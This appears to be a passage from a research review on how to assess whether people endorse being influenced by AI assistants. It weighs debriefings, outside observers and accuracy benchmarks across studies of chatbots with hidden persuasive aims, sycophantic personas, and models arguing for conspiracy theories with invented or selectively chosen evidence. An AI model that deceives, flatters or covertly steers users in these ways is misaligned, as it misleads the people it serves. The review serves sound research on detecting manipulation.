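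Average support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The instructions, which told people what the chatbot was for, cut its effect roughly in half. The label probably told people nothing new, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

People who find out about the aim afterwards may not take back half of what they were persuaded of. They have to remember which arguments moved them and work out what they would have thought without them, whereas someone who knows in advance can question each argument as it arrives. The advice ratings that Smith and colleagues collected are consistent with this. After the full reveal, unwarned participants still rated the advice slightly more favourably on all five questions than warned participants had before the reveal. For accuracy,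 for example, unwarned participants gave it 3.93 and warned participants 3.76.

Advance notice doesn't always work, however. In the book experiment, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book when given the warning and labels, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people who received the warning still said they had noticed no steering. One plausible reason is that they knew only that the chatbot would promote certain books, whereas participants in the policy experiment had read their chatbot's instructions. The tasks also differ, and people may resist a political campaign more than a recommendation for a novel.

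The remaining 6.3-point shift occurred among people who had read the chatbot's instructions, but it may not all be influence they knowingly accepted. Compared with participants who saw only the AI label, they found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Some of them may have accepted the argument but not the way the campaign delivered it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared different groups of people, so their results can't show whether any individual would have given the same answer with and without the disclosure. The results do suggest that a debriefing study would benefit from a separate group that learns about the hidden aim in advance. Researchers could then measure how much the debriefed group's judgements differ from those of people who knew all along.

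### New information or reactance?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* attributes the drop in keep rates to reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is threatening their freedom to choose. The other obvious explanation is that the debriefing gave people relevant information.

After the debrief, the saver may lower her rating of the fund because learning about the commission makes her doubt what the assistant told her. That is a reasonable response to evidence. But if she lowers it only because she resents being pushed, she might reject a good fund as readily as a bad one. Resentment is a reasonable basis for rating the assistant's methods, but not for rating the fund.

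The warned book buyers are ambiguous evidence for reactance. Their keep rate fell as much as anyone's, even though they had seen which books were sponsored and the debriefing should have told them little. But 60% of them had noticed no steering, so the debriefing may have been news to them. The researchers suggest that people found it more informative than the labels. It also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, which could have hinted at the answer the researchers expected.

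Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured two common signs of reactance, counterarguing and anger. Participants who had read the chatbot's instructions argued against it more in their own minds, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Their anger was only 0.13 points higher, which was not statistically significant, and average anger in every group stayed below 2. This looks more like scrutiny than resentment. The disclosure's effect on either measure didn't detectably depend on whether participants had initially opposed the policy.

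This is decent evidence against reactance as the main response to advance notice, but I wouldn't extend it to debriefings, because someone who learns afterwards that she was fooled has more to be angry about than someone who read the chatbot's instructions beforehand. The researchers also measured anger and counterarguing after the attitude question, so they can't establish that scrutiny caused the smaller shift.

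The random sponsorship in the book experiment offers a better test. Some participants ignored the chatbot's pitch and chose a book without a sponsor, so learning which books were sponsored gives them little reason to think less of their own. If they gave up their books as often as people with sponsored ones, resentment would be a better explanation than the information about sponsorship. If only people with sponsored books changed their minds, the information would be the better explanation, although some of them might still be acting out of resentment.

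Researchers should also ask one group twice, revealing nothing in between, to see whether their answers change. Benjamin and colleagues did something similar with their placebo questions about retirement investments, and students rarely changed those answers. The book experiment and the one by Smith and colleagues had no such group, because everyone received a debriefing. The people who bought nothing in Liang and colleagues' study come closest, since they gave a second rating without learning anything new, but the published averages don't show them separately.

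With a control group, researchers could also vary the content of the debriefing. One group of savers could hear only about the exit charge, another only about the commission, and a third about both. If endorsement dropped after savers heard about the exit charge, that would mostly reflect what they had learned about the fund. A drop after hearing about the commission would be harder to interpret, because a hidden motive gives savers reason both to distrust the advice and to be annoyed. Asking them separately about their anger, the fund and the assistant's methods would help separate distrust from annoyance.

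### Weeks later

The book experiment, the study by Smith and colleagues and the one by Liang and colleagues each took place in a single session. Participants had no time to forget the conversation or to need the money for something else, so neither can explain why their answers changed. But the single session also meant that no one gave both a debrief rating and a judgement weeks later, so we can't tell from these studies whether the saver's 70 is typical of someone who will later say 35.

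A longer gap gives people time to forget. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite experiments in which the effects of a conversation with a chatbot lasted for weeks, and people may well remember a belief for longer than they remember where it came from. Suppose the saver's rating rises from 70 to 75 after three months. She might have thought it over and decided that the commission didn't matter much, or forgotten about it. A researcher could ask participants what they remember, then remind a random half of them about the commission before asking for their judgement. If the reminded half gave lower ratings, forgetting would account for some of the apparent approval.

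Researchers need a comparison group to separate the assistant's effect on later ratings from the effect of changed circumstances. The saver's rating fell by 35 points in a year, partly because she wanted to buy a house. Suppose similar savers chose the same fund after talking to an assistant that earned no commission, and their average rating fell by 20 points over the same year. If 35 points is the typical fall for savers who used the commission-earning assistant, only 15 points of it would be specific to that assistant. The comparison would also account for a bad year in the markets, provided that the researchers assigned savers to the two assistants at random.

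Some participants will also drop out. In the study by Benjamin and colleagues, about 60% of the students didn't come back for the second session. If savers who regret the fund are less willing to answer another questionnaire about it, the average delayed judgement will be too favourable. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the debrief ratings of participants who return with the debrief ratings of those who don't.

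To find out what people think after a month without a debriefing, researchers would have to leave them deceived for that month, possibly with their money badly invested. That is hard to justify ethically when the decision is serious, so most participants in a follow-up will already know about the influence. Ordinary users of a commercial assistant usually get no debriefing, so their later judgements may be quite different from those of participants.

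## Whether the people influenced and outside observers agree

Outside observers can judge a conversation even when nobody has debriefed the user, so for most commercial assistants theirs may be the only informed judgment available. The user may disagree with it, though. Researchers have been comparing the views of influenced people and outside observers longest in studies of nudges.

### Reading about a nudge and facing one

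In surveys, majorities in most of the countries studied support most common nudges. But people who read about nudges that work on automatic thinking, such as a preselected option, also tend to see them as a threat to autonomy and freedom of choice.

In three experiments with 2,083 participants in total, researchers questioned people who had just faced such a default themselves. In the first two, participants imagined moving into a flat and chose between green and standard versions of ten appliances. Each green version added $1 to $7 to the monthly rent. Some participants got the green versions unless they opted out, some got the standard versions unless they opted in, and some had to choose each time. In the third, participants chose whether to keep a 20-cent bonus or donate it to hurricane relief. Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how much they had felt in control of the decision.

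| | Opt-out default | No default | Opt-in default |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: green appliances chosen | 6.75 | 4.23 | 3.38 |
| First experiment: autonomy | 7.88 | 7.78 | 7.55 |
| Second experiment: green appliances chosen | 7.46 | 4.72 | 4.14 |
| Second experiment: autonomy | 7.84 | 7.72 | 7.49 |
| Third experiment: share who donated | 44.4% | 35.5% | 25.9% |
| Third experiment: autonomy | 7.92 | 7.92 | 7.90 |

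The opt-out default changed choices a great deal without making people feel less in control. In every experiment, people were also most satisfied with their choice under the opt-out default. In the third experiment, people given that default were slightly more likely to say that something was trying to influence them, but they hardly objected.

The participants may not have understood what the default was doing, so the researchers told half of those in the second and third experiments, before they chose, which way the format would tend to push them. This made no detectable difference to choices overall. Autonomy ratings stayed the same in the second experiment and fell slightly in the third, from 7.99 to 7.84. Wachner and colleagues had also found that being open about a default may not affect how autonomous people feel.

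However, 38% of those who received the explanation in the second experiment, and 47% in the third, failed a question about it. In the third experiment, those who passed donated almost as often without a default (41.9%) as with the opt-out default (42.6%). The default may have had almost no effect on them, so their high autonomy ratings are weak evidence of how people judge being influenced. The second experiment provides better evidence, although participants were only imagining the flat. Those who passed still chose many more green appliances under the opt-out default than without one (7.31 against 4.70), and they rated their autonomy at 7.84.

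The researchers also excluded participants who couldn't say how the choice had been set up. In the first experiment, this left 60 people in the opt-out group and 115 in each of the others. Some of the excluded people may never have noticed the default, and a critic of hidden influence would worry about them most.

The ratings may also have depended more on what people chose than on how the default influenced them. In the third experiment, donors felt 0.32 standard deviations more autonomous and 0.56 more satisfied than people who kept the money. This was true whichever default they faced. Across all three experiments pooled, the opt-out default raised satisfaction by only 0.13 standard deviations over having no default. Donors had just given money to hurricane victims, so they had a reason to feel good about their decision that survey respondents reading about a pre-ticked box lacked. This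 could explain part of the gap between the surveys and the experiments.

Those respondents imagined facing a default and predicted their own reactions, though, whereas an outside observer who reads the saver's transcript judges what happened to somebody else. These judgments can differ, since people tend to think persuasion works better on others than on themselves. A reader might be confident she would ignore the assistant's flattery and still think the assistant took advantage of the saver. To separate these perspectives, researchers would need to use the same nudge for three groups, with one facing it, a second imagining facing it and a third watching someone else face it. The three experiments included only people who faced the default, and their results could also differ from the surveys' because the nudges, questions and participants were different.

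### Thumbs-up ratings and flagged conversations

Researchers can compare users' ratings of real AI conversations with an outside judgement of the same conversations. The largest such study is *Who's in Charge?*, which researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions published in January 2026. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025.

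They wanted to know whether the assistant was disempowering people, which they define in terms of three possible problems: inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't authentically the person's own, and actions that don't fit the person's values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could persuade him that the forest is worthless scrubland, pressure him into putting economic needs above the environment, or draft a public comment for him that doesn't reflect what he thinks.

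A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these distortions. Their method had three main steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, for instance, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe.
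3. If the rating was moderate or severe, the larger model also looked for signs that the distortion had really happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs of actual belief distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%. The researchers detected no cases of actual distortion in value judgements.

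Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The initial screening missed just over 10% of the conversations that had any moderate or severe rating.

Users can give Claude's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers applied the same severity ratings to conversations with this feedback. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations that the rating model flagged as moderate or severe had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. At first sight, this suggests that users' judgments conflict with the outside ratings.

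A thumbs-up is a user's immediate rating of a reply, while a flag concerns what the conversation could do to the user, so a thumbs-up on a flagged conversation isn't clearly a conflict. Suppose a man asks Claude to write to his estranged brother and gets a warm, well-written letter. He may reasonably give it a thumbs-up, and the model may reasonably flag the conversation because he has handed over something that ought to come from him. His thumbs-up also isn't a debrief rating, because nobody told him about the flag.

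The topic of conversation could also explain some of the difference. The model flagged about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software development. If people rate relationship advice more favorably than coding help, flagged conversations will tend to get higher ratings even if manipulation has no effect on ratings. Comparing flagged and unflagged conversations on the same topic would help to rule this out.

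#### When regret is part of the definition

The cases with signs of actual distortion are more informative about endorsement, because users' later comments sometimes show what they thought of the influence. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, then ended relationships or lost money. Most still held those beliefs. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and soon regretted it, often because the words didn't sound like their own.

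One would expect these groups to rate their conversations very differently, since someone who thinks the assistant has shown him the truth has reason to approve, whereas someone who has just alienated her sister doesn't. A difference in ratings wouldn't show that users recognise distorted actions better than distorted beliefs. Regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify distorted actions, so low approval among the detected cases is partly built into the definition. A woman who sent a message that went against her values and never realised it could approve of the conversation, and the model would have no regret to detect.

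The same problem may explain why the researchers found no distorted value judgements. Their method can detect these only if the user recognises the harm and says so in the same conversation. The outside verdict then depends on the user's own later judgement, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

The researchers also tested a preference model, which developers use during training to score replies by how much people would prefer them. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential for distortion. A language model's ratings can therefore match or contradict the users' ratings, depending on whether its task is to choose the better reply or to look for distortion. A company that reports an AI judge's ratings of its assistant needs to say what task the judge was given.

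### Manipulative tactics and changed beliefs

Researchers can have outsiders count the manipulative tactics in an assistant's replies instead of asking them for an overall verdict. If the count predicted how far people's beliefs would move, a developer could test a new assistant just by reading its replies.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, looked for such a link in nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100 and then learned more about the topic in one of three ways:

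- They talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- They talked to the same model with a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. It also had orders not to deceive them or invent facts.
- They read a set of cards that favoured one side, without talking to a model.

Afterwards, participants rated the belief again and decided whether to act on it, including by committing money. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was.

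This doesn't show that the tactics are harmless or useless. A reply without manipulative tactics can still change someone's mind with good evidence, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy. They also regard manipulation as a harm in itself, whether or not it works. On that view, counting tactics can be a sound way to judge how an assistant treated someone, even if the count doesn't predict what she now believes. The ten outsiders in the saver's case could likewise be right that the flattery was wrong, even if it had no effect on her.

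*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared outside judgements with belief shifts in individual conversations. The researchers had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice and released the results as a dataset called PUPPET. In some conversations the assistant had a harmful hidden aim, such as persuading people that high-risk investments are generally beneficial. In others it had a prosocial hidden aim, one the researchers considered good for people, and in the rest it had no hidden aim.

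The researchers used GPT-4o to score every transcript with four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. They compared the nine resulting scores with the size of each person's belief shift in either direction. The rating of overall persuasiveness had the strongest correlation, 0.137, which means it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how far people moved. The other eight scores, which covered qualities such as truthfulness, fairness and the presence of manipulation, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04.

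Noise can't fully explain these low correlations, because belief shifts were partly predictable. When the researchers gave four language models the transcripts and asked them directly to predict each person's final rating, the predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. Some of this accuracy may come from the initial ratings, which the models also saw, rather than from the conversations. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100, for example, can't move up far.

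The detectors may also have done badly because the assistants with harmful and prosocial aims had the same instructions about tactics. Before each reply, the software offered the model three tactics drawn at random, of which it could use one or none. Yet people moved about 10 points towards the harmful aims and hardly at all towards the prosocial ones. An observer who only counted tactics would probably have scored both kinds of conversation alike. Giving the assistant a profile of the person made no significant difference to belief shift, although many people would find a personalised attempt more objectionable.

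#### Who decided that the aim was wrong?

The researchers decided which aims were harmful, so the 10-point shift relates belief change to an outside moral judgement. It does not show that people are most easily influenced towards things they would object to, because the participants might have judged the aims differently. The participants may also have moved less towards the prosocial aims because they already agreed with them.

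After revealing the aim, the researchers asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it was morally wrong. They don't report how the answers relate to belief shift. If the people whose beliefs shifted most also judged the aim least harshly, that would suggest the influence had shaped their moral judgement too. It could also mean that people who saw nothing wrong with the aim were easier to persuade. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need to ask some participants about the aim before the conversation.

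Even this rating would not measure endorsement, because the saver might condemn the secret commission and still stand by her purchase. Another of Shen and colleagues' questions comes closer. Before the reveal, participants rated how manipulative the assistant had been. Comparing those ratings with the judgments of people who read the same transcripts would show whether outsiders can identify the conversations that felt manipulative to participants.

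### Whether observers agree with one another

Before comparing outsiders with the saver, researchers need to know whether the outsiders agree among themselves. Kappa, the statistic that Smith and colleagues used for this, measures agreement beyond what two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each read the same 100 replies and flag 30 as manipulative. They both flag 18 and both pass 58, so they agree on 76%. If each had flagged 30 replies at random, they would both flag a reply 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both pass it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), for 58% agreement by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.43. Each reader passes 12 of the 30 replies the other flags.

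Correcting for chance matters even more when readers are looking for something rare. In the Claude study, fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for distorted beliefs. A program that never flagged a severe case would agree with an accurate reader more than 99.9% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

The invented readers' kappa falls within the range of 0.35 to 0.49 that Smith and colleagues' two human labellers reached. A language model that labelled the same replies agreed far less with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.010 to 0.106. The team had hoped to use such a model to warn people about manipulation during a conversation, but they gave up on it and instead had the chatbot record its chosen tactic before writing each reply.

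It is hard to say why the classifier in the Claude study had much better results. It rated how serious a problem was across a whole conversation, which may be easier than naming the tactic in a single reply. The measures of agreement also differ, and coming within one level of a human rating is much easier than reaching a high kappa.

#### The limit on any correlation

Low agreement between readers limits how closely their verdicts can match anything else, including the saver's ratings. When two readers give yes-or-no answers and flag the same share of replies, kappa equals the correlation between their answers. If the readers are also equally good and make unrelated mistakes, kappa can be used to estimate the reliability of a single reader. By the formula for measurement error, the answers of a reader with a reliability of 0.43 could be expected to correlate at most √0.43 ≈ 0.65 with a perfect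 measure of the same thing.

Smith and colleagues' readers labelled tactics and incentives, so their kappas give only a rough idea of the limit. Still, a perfect classifier could have reached roughly 0.6 to 0.7 with readers like these, and the model reached about 0.1 at best, which suggests that inconsistent human labels weren't its main problem.

Using more readers raises the limit. If one reader has reliability *r*, the average of *k* readers has:

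reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

When *r* is 0.43, the combined ratings of three readers have a reliability of 0.69, and those of ten have a reliability of 0.88. The highest expected correlation with a perfect measure rises from 0.65 for one reader to 0.83 for three and 0.94 for ten. The saver's ten outsiders are therefore much more useful together than any one of them alone, as long as they don't share a mistake, such as not knowing about the exit charge.

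This calculation treats every disagreement between readers as error, but some disagreements are about values. Suppose five of the saver's ten outside readers think flattery has no place in financial advice and score the influence at 30, while the other five think everyone expects a little flattery and score it at 90. Their average is 60, as in the original example, but none of them gave that score. Recruiting more readers would make the average more stable without making it a better description of anyone's view. It would be more useful here to report both groups' scores and find out which group the saver agrees with.

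Training can help when readers disagree because the task is unclear. In another part of their study, Smith and colleagues sorted users' messages into 16 kinds of response, such as asking for evidence or refusing a suggestion. Three members of the team refined the definitions on 30 conversations and discussed their disagreements. They then labelled 20 more conversations independently and reached an agreement of 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Asking for evidence is probably easier to recognise than manipulation, so the same training might improve agreement less when readers label tactics. Training would also teach readers to apply the same rule, so they could agree perfectly with each other even if the people being influenced thought the rule was wrong.

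### What the user's replies give away

Outsiders who read a transcript may also judge from the user's replies how far the assistant influenced her. This inference can be checked against Smith and colleagues' labels for 1,927 messages from the 238 participants who saw live warnings about the chatbot's tactics. Despite the warnings, 40.5% of the messages contained no resistance. Another 28.4% disputed what the chatbot had said, but only 4.6% challenged its motives.

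People who resisted in fewer of their messages tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, but the correlation was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in belief shift. The labels were fairly reliable, so careless labelling can't be the main reason the correlation is so weak.

Challenging the chatbot's motives was not reliably correlated with moving towards its aim (−0.08). People who challenged its motives more often tended to change their beliefs less in either direction, but this correlation was also weak (−0.15). An outsider who reads an accusation of bias in a transcript therefore has little reason to assume that the user escaped the influence. A polite reply doesn't show that the user accepted it, either. The saver, for example, may have thanked the assistant while privately doubting its advice.

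The people influenced and outside observers might agree more if people are asked about particular replies. While developing their warnings, Smith and colleagues took 12 people back through their conversations and showed them labels for the chatbot's tactics. One participant had felt the chatbot was pushing them somewhere but couldn't tell how until they saw the labels. Nobody rejected a label outright, and several people said the labels matched what they had already sensed.

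This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because people saw the labels before saying what they thought of the replies. They had also talked to an early version of the chatbot, which was often so obvious that they noticed the manipulation without help. A more informative study would ask people to mark the replies where they felt pushed before they see any labels, and have outsiders mark the same transcript independently. Researchers could then compare both sets of marks with the chatbot's own record of its tactics. If the outsiders found tactics that the users had missed, that would support the claim that detachment helps. There would be reason to trust the users if they had felt pressure in replies that the outsiders thought were harmless.

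## Whether approval and accuracy agree

After her debriefing, the saver gave the assistant's influence a rating of 70, although the fund met only one of her five needs. Several research teams have compared people's ratings of an AI system with a standard of correctness, to study how often people approve of a system that misinforms them or serves them badly. Participants rated the AI or its replies, not the belief it had left them with, and usually did so straight after the conversation. One team used a fact-check as its standard, another an answer key, and another the verdict of strangers on Reddit.

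### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A language model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated it again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that argued for one was nearly always pushing people towards a false belief.

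In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Average belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The effects were similar with the standard version of GPT-4o in the second experiment, where belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. Arguing for the truth was not significantly more persuasive on average in either experiment, although very large changes in belief were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory when the model argued against it, while 7% moved that far towards it when the model argued for it.

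Participants in the first experiment also rated the AI more highly when it was misleading them:

| Measure | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave new information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative, not adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Rise in trust in AI (7-point scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Participants found the two versions about equally biased. The second experiment gave much the same results, except that the difference in trust fell just short of significance.

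Invented evidence is bound to be new to participants, so the higher rating for new information was in a sense justified. The rating for strength of argument is more worrying, because 26.5% of the claims the AI made in favour of the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of those it made against them. Costello and colleagues point out that participants had picked theories they found partly credible. An AI that argued against one therefore challenged their judgement, which may be why it seemed less collaborative.

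One sentence in the paper conflicts with these results. It reports that, across all four experiments combined, people rated the AI that argued against the theories higher overall, by 0.23 standard deviations. The paper doesn't explain the conflict, and its discussion repeats that people preferred the misleading AI. The sentence may have the two groups reversed, since the difference in trust it reports (0.09) is the same size as the one in the first two experiments but in the opposite direction. The item-by-item ratings seem more reliable.

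#### What a correction changed

Participants whom the AI had steered towards a theory then read that it might have used false information, and had a second AI conversation that rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 below the start. This fits the argument that people accept a belief on the assumption that it is true. But the correction came within minutes and was itself a persuasive conversation with an AI, so the result doesn't show that just learning that the first AI was misleading them would have changed people's minds.

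The researchers didn't ask participants to rate the first AI again after the correction. Smith and colleagues repeated the ratings but not the belief question. An experiment that repeated both would show whether people who drop a false belief also withdraw their approval of the AI that gave it to them.

#### True claims and false conclusions

In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average rise in belief fell to 4.6 points. When it argued against the theories, belief still fell by 11.0 points. In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to argue for a theory, it did not really do so when limited to accurate arguments, and belief fell by 14.4 points. These conversations account for part of the improvement.

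When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as it had been without the restriction. It could still pick suggestive facts and leave out the context. In each of the first three experiments, the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. Checking only whether the model's statements were true would miss this, as it would have missed the saver's exit charge.

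The fourth experiment included a measure that did favour the truth. Before and after talking to one of four newer models, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for them, but none significantly increased the share of people who would post in favour. (GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.) When the models argued against the theories, the share who would post in favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against rose by 22.2.

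Willingness to say something in public may be a better sign that a person accepts it as their own than a rating on a slider. If so, people endorsed the false beliefs less than their belief ratings suggested. But they may have been reluctant to speak publicly just because they were afraid of looking foolish, since spreading false claims can damage a person's reputation.

### Harmful choices and helpful assistants

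One might expect ratings of helpfulness to depend more on results than ratings of arguments do. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this with 233 people, who considered either three purchases or three emotional problems. For each one, participants read a request from an imaginary user and rated four options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. The neutral agent was told to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden aim of steering people toward a particular harmful option, and the third agent had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

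The researchers decided in advance which option was best. For purchases, it was the one that fitted an imaginary user's needs and budget, so choices were not judged against the participants' own needs. The other options included a product that might not exist and one with a costly subscription. For emotional problems, the best option was to make a plan and seek support, and the harmful ones were avoidance, venting and self-blame. That standard comes from research on what tends to help people, so it may not suit everyone.

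| Agent | Switched to a harmful purchase | Called the agent helpful | Switched to a harmful emotional response | Called the agent helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 12.8% | 87.1% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 86.8% | 42.3% | 86.4% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 41.5% | 75.6% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one, but the gap between the agents is large in both sets.

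When a user calls her shopping assistant helpful, this reveals little about whether it is manipulative. If half of all shopping assistants behaved like the neutral agent and half like the manipulative one, the chance that hers is manipulative would be 50% before she comments. If she calls it helpful, the chance becomes 86.8 / (86.8 + 97.5), or 47%. If she doesn't, it rises to 13.2 / (13.2 + 2.5), or 84%. A complaint is much more informative than praise, but few people complain. The 84% is also rough, because each group had only about 40 people and the 2.5% is probably one person. For emotional problems, the same calculation gives 50% after praise and 51% after a complaint, so neither would help identify a manipulative assistant.

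The agent with a list of tactics received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, but it did no more harm than the simpler manipulative agent. For purchases, 28.9% of its users mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the simpler agent. Users may therefore have approved of it less because they noticed its tactics, rather than because of the harm it did.

### How much agreement people like

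Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, varied how readily an AI agrees with its users by giving GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The objective persona had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, the baseline had no special instructions, a third was mildly sycophantic, and a fourth was strongly sycophantic.

They measured accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of questions with an answer key, and repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The objective persona ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic persona and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. All four scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test without any pressure, so the differences on TruthfulQA came from how easily each one accepted wrong answers when challenged.

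Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. On five-point scales, they rated the objective persona lower than the strongly sycophantic one for respect (3.66 against 4.47), and lower than the baseline for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

These results don't show that people preferred to be misinformed. The accuracy scores come from a benchmark that no participant saw, and the policy proposals have no answer key, so nobody measured whether participants' beliefs became more or less accurate. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the study compares four personas on two unrelated tasks, and that they can't tell whether people disliked that the objective persona disagreed or how it disagreed.

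Approval also didn't rise steadily as accuracy fell. Accuracy was 51 points lower with the strongly sycophantic persona than with the baseline, but respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the two. Only the objective persona received lower approval ratings.

#### Being told you were right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. Compared with the critical reply, the supportive one made them feel more in the right, by 2.07 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. It also made them less willing to apologise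 or put things right, by 1.34 and 1.04 points. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI, and the effects were 1.03 points for feeling in the right and 0.49 for willingness to apologise or put things right.

People nevertheless preferred the supportive AI. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed ratings for one of the imagined-conflict experiments and the live one. In both, participants rated the supportive replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the AI again. They described the supportive and critical AIs as "objective" or "fair" about equally often.

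For the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict was treated as the correct answer. That verdict is a third-party opinion rather than a measure of accuracy, although the forum's users had no stake in the dispute. The real conflicts had no correct answer to compare against, because nobody had judged who was in the wrong. The critical AI also had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were, so someone who had behaved well would have got a more accurate answer from the flattering AI. The live experiment therefore shows that people prefer being told they were right to being told they were wrong, but it doesn't show that they prefer inaccurate advice.

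Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, made a fairer comparison, between a sycophantic AI and a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Over three weeks of conversations about personal problems, participants found the sycophantic AI more helpful. In another experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, but these answers suggest that a high rating and a low accuracy score need not conflict, because someone can feel well understood by an assistant that gives her bad advice.

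#### When more flattery is less popular

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a case in which flattery lowered people's approval of an AI. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, including dividing an investment portfolio and forecasting share prices. Some tasks had a right answer and others depended on the participant's preferences. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding.

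The ordinary AI was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. It still improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer, by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no conversation. Participants' confidence that they had made the best decision also rose, by 0.14 on these tasks and by almost as much (0.12) on tasks without a right answer. A conversation may make people more confident whether or not it makes them more accurate, so the gains in both on tasks with a right answer don't establish that approval and accuracy agree.

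Participants rated a version instructed to be more sycophantic as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as users want. This would also explain why, in Naveed and Fain's study, the sycophantic personas got no more approval than the baseline and the objective persona got less. It also fits the results of Ibrahim and colleagues, who had removed validating language from their neutral AI, making it less affirming than an ordinary model.

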